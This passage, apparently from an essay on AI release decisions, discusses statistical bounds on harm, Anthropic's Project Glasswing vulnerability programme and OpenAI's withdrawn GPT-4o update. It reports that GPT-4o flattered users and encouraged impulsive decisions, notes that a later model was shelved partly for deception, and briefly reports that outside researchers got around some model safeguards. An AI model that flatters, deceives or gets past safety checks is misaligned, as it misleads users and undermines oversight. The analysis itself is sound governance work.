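By the rule of three, 1,000,000 sessions without harm put the upper bound on the rate of harm at about 3 per million. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 3 per million, a record with no harm would have been unlikely.

This assumes that the developer notices every harm. If it notices only a fraction d of them, noticed harms occur at a rate of d × p. The clean record limits that rate to 3/n, so the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). If the developer notices 1% of harms, the same clean record gives a bound of 300 per million, which would allow about 3,000 harms over the next 10,000,000 sessions instead of 30.

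The laboratory can estimate d by having its own staff stage harmless imitations of misuse. If its monitors catch 60 out of 100, d is about 60%, and the bound is 5 per million. Real attackers probably hide their intentions better than staff do, so the true d is likely to be lower and the bound higher. If the monitors catch none of the 100, the laboratory cannot set a useful bound.

Sessions may not be independent either. Suppose 10,000 people each use the model 100 times, and each person is either harmless throughout or harmful throughout. The million sessions then provide only 10,000 independent observations, and the bound is 3 harmful people per 10,000. The rule also applies only to future users who resemble past ones. A million harmless sessions by vetted security staff would be weak evidence of what happens when anyone can sign up.

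### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave access only to vetted users. These were the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report what it learned within 90 days.

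Anthropic chose the partners itself. It published no selection procedure in April, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said the partners were all organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group included industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. These criteria are sensible, but they don't explain how Anthropic chose among the many organisations that met them. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

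Anthropic published its progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), early, on 22 May. The company reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only flaws rated high or critical at some stage of that work.

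| Stage by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers found they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed they were serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without checking them because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had also had little time to fix the flaws, since the usual deadline before disclosure is 90 days, and Anthropic thought it might have missed some fixes. Even so, the programme showed that the main difficulty was now checking and fixing flaws fast enough, rather than finding them.

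Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. The 15 maintainers in the invented case fear the same burden. Anthropic mentioned the request in its update, but also said it aimed to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws as quickly as possible. It did not say whether it had slowed its reporting for any of them. Slower reporting would ease the burden on maintainers, but an unreported flaw remains open to any attacker who finds it independently.

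Anthropic shifted some of its support towards repairs. It formed a partnership to help maintainers sort through reports, and in August it created a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which could help a maintainer write a repair but don't pay anyone for the time spent checking it.

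What Anthropic learned also seems to have influenced who got access. It said conversations with partners, maintainers and governments had informed the June expansion. The decision to open a version to the public depended more on safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 with protections it considered sufficient. Outside testers had spent weeks attacking those protections, so the work was clearly well advanced, but an outsider reading the 2 June statement would not have expected a release so soon.

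After the launch, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the most specialised part of its three-tier vetting programme.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, answering a critic of Anthropic's record, later said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February and had probably given up a significant part of its lead by waiting until June. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Defenders with access to Mythos had a head start of about six months, roughly the time the Brown students took to publish their version of GPT-2. The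 delay was useful even though a rival caught up, because defenders could use that time to repair software.

Anthropic consulted the partners, but none of its accounts describes them having a vote on when to widen access. Maintainers outside the programme had no say in how many of the model's reports they received. Smaller companies that used the same software had to wait for their suppliers to fix it. Patients and bank customers, whose safety was the reason for the programme, appear in the announcements only as numbers of people an attack could affect.

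### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The usage evidence a developer collects can also be misleading. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI later explained that its automated tests had generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been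 discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, then restored the previous version of the model within days. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' impressions. A commentary reprinted in ISPR's *Perils of presence* likewise criticised OpenAI for favouring the enthusiasm of a larger group of ordinary users over the testers' views.

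The favourable measurements were probably accurate, but they measured the wrong thing. People often enjoy agreement, so a quick rating can't show whether they will regret taking the advice a month later. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The ratings also came only from users, so someone whose partner made a reckless decision with a chatbot's encouragement could not rate the chatbot's response.

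The trial's size was also a problem. Suppose it had included 10,000 people and none had been visibly harmed. By the rule of three, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or up to 150,000 people among 500 million users.

Franzen reports that OpenAI said it would formally treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would give more weight to the impressions of experienced testers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training and more ways for users to give feedback. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because it was deceptive. That is consistent with the first promise, though OpenAI hasn't said the promise led to the decision.

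Testers' unease may not always justify stopping a launch, since testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. A developer could keep its own count by recording each concern before launch and checking months later whether it was justified. Meanwhile, it could treat unease as a reason to investigate further. If OpenAI had asked its testers to spend another week working out what felt wrong, they might well have identified the flattery.

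### When people's values change

A developer sometimes has to reopen a decision even though all its forecasts were right. In *Design for Value Change* (2021), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that the values relevant to a technology can change while people are using it, and that value-sensitive design had paid little attention to this. He distinguishes several kinds of change. A new value can emerge, as environmental sustainability did in the late twentieth century, or an existing value can become relevant to a technology for the first time. People can also change which values they put first, how they understand a value, or what they think it requires in practice.

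All of these could happen with the coding model. Maintainers who accepted ten extra hours a week might change their priorities after a year and decide that they care more about choosing their own work than about fixing flaws quickly. General users might change what they mean by accountability. They might start by thinking it means knowing who approved a repair, and later think it should include compensation when the repair fails.

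Using a technology can cause such changes, because it puts people in situations they have not had to judge before. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) studied online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. As commenters imagined living among people who wore them, they worked out new ideas of what privacy should protect. A survey from before anyone had heard of the glasses could not have recorded those ideas.

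This worsens a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to change early on, when people know little about its effects, and is difficult to change by the time they know more. Van de Poel recommends designing for this problem, for example by making a system adaptable so that its designers can alter it later. A hosted model is adaptable in that sense. Anyone can adapt a model with open weights to their own values, which helps communities the developer overlooked, but nobody can adapt all the copies.

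People can change their minds about a release without changing their values. For example, if people worry less about publishing GPT-2 now than they did in 2019, the main reason is probably that far more capable models are available. As before release, the laboratory can distinguish changed estimates from changed values by showing people the new evidence and asking them again.

Reopening decisions also has drawbacks. Researchers who have built their work around hosted access need some assurance that it won't be at risk after every survey. The laboratory could review the decision every six months and let any five of the 15 maintainers call an earlier review.

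The laboratory also has to be careful about who attends the review, because people can get used to a burden they would have rejected at the outset, and those who didn't may have left. If three of the 15 maintainers have given up their projects because of the extra work, a review with only the other 12 will make the release look more acceptable than it was. The laboratory should find the three who left and ask them as well.
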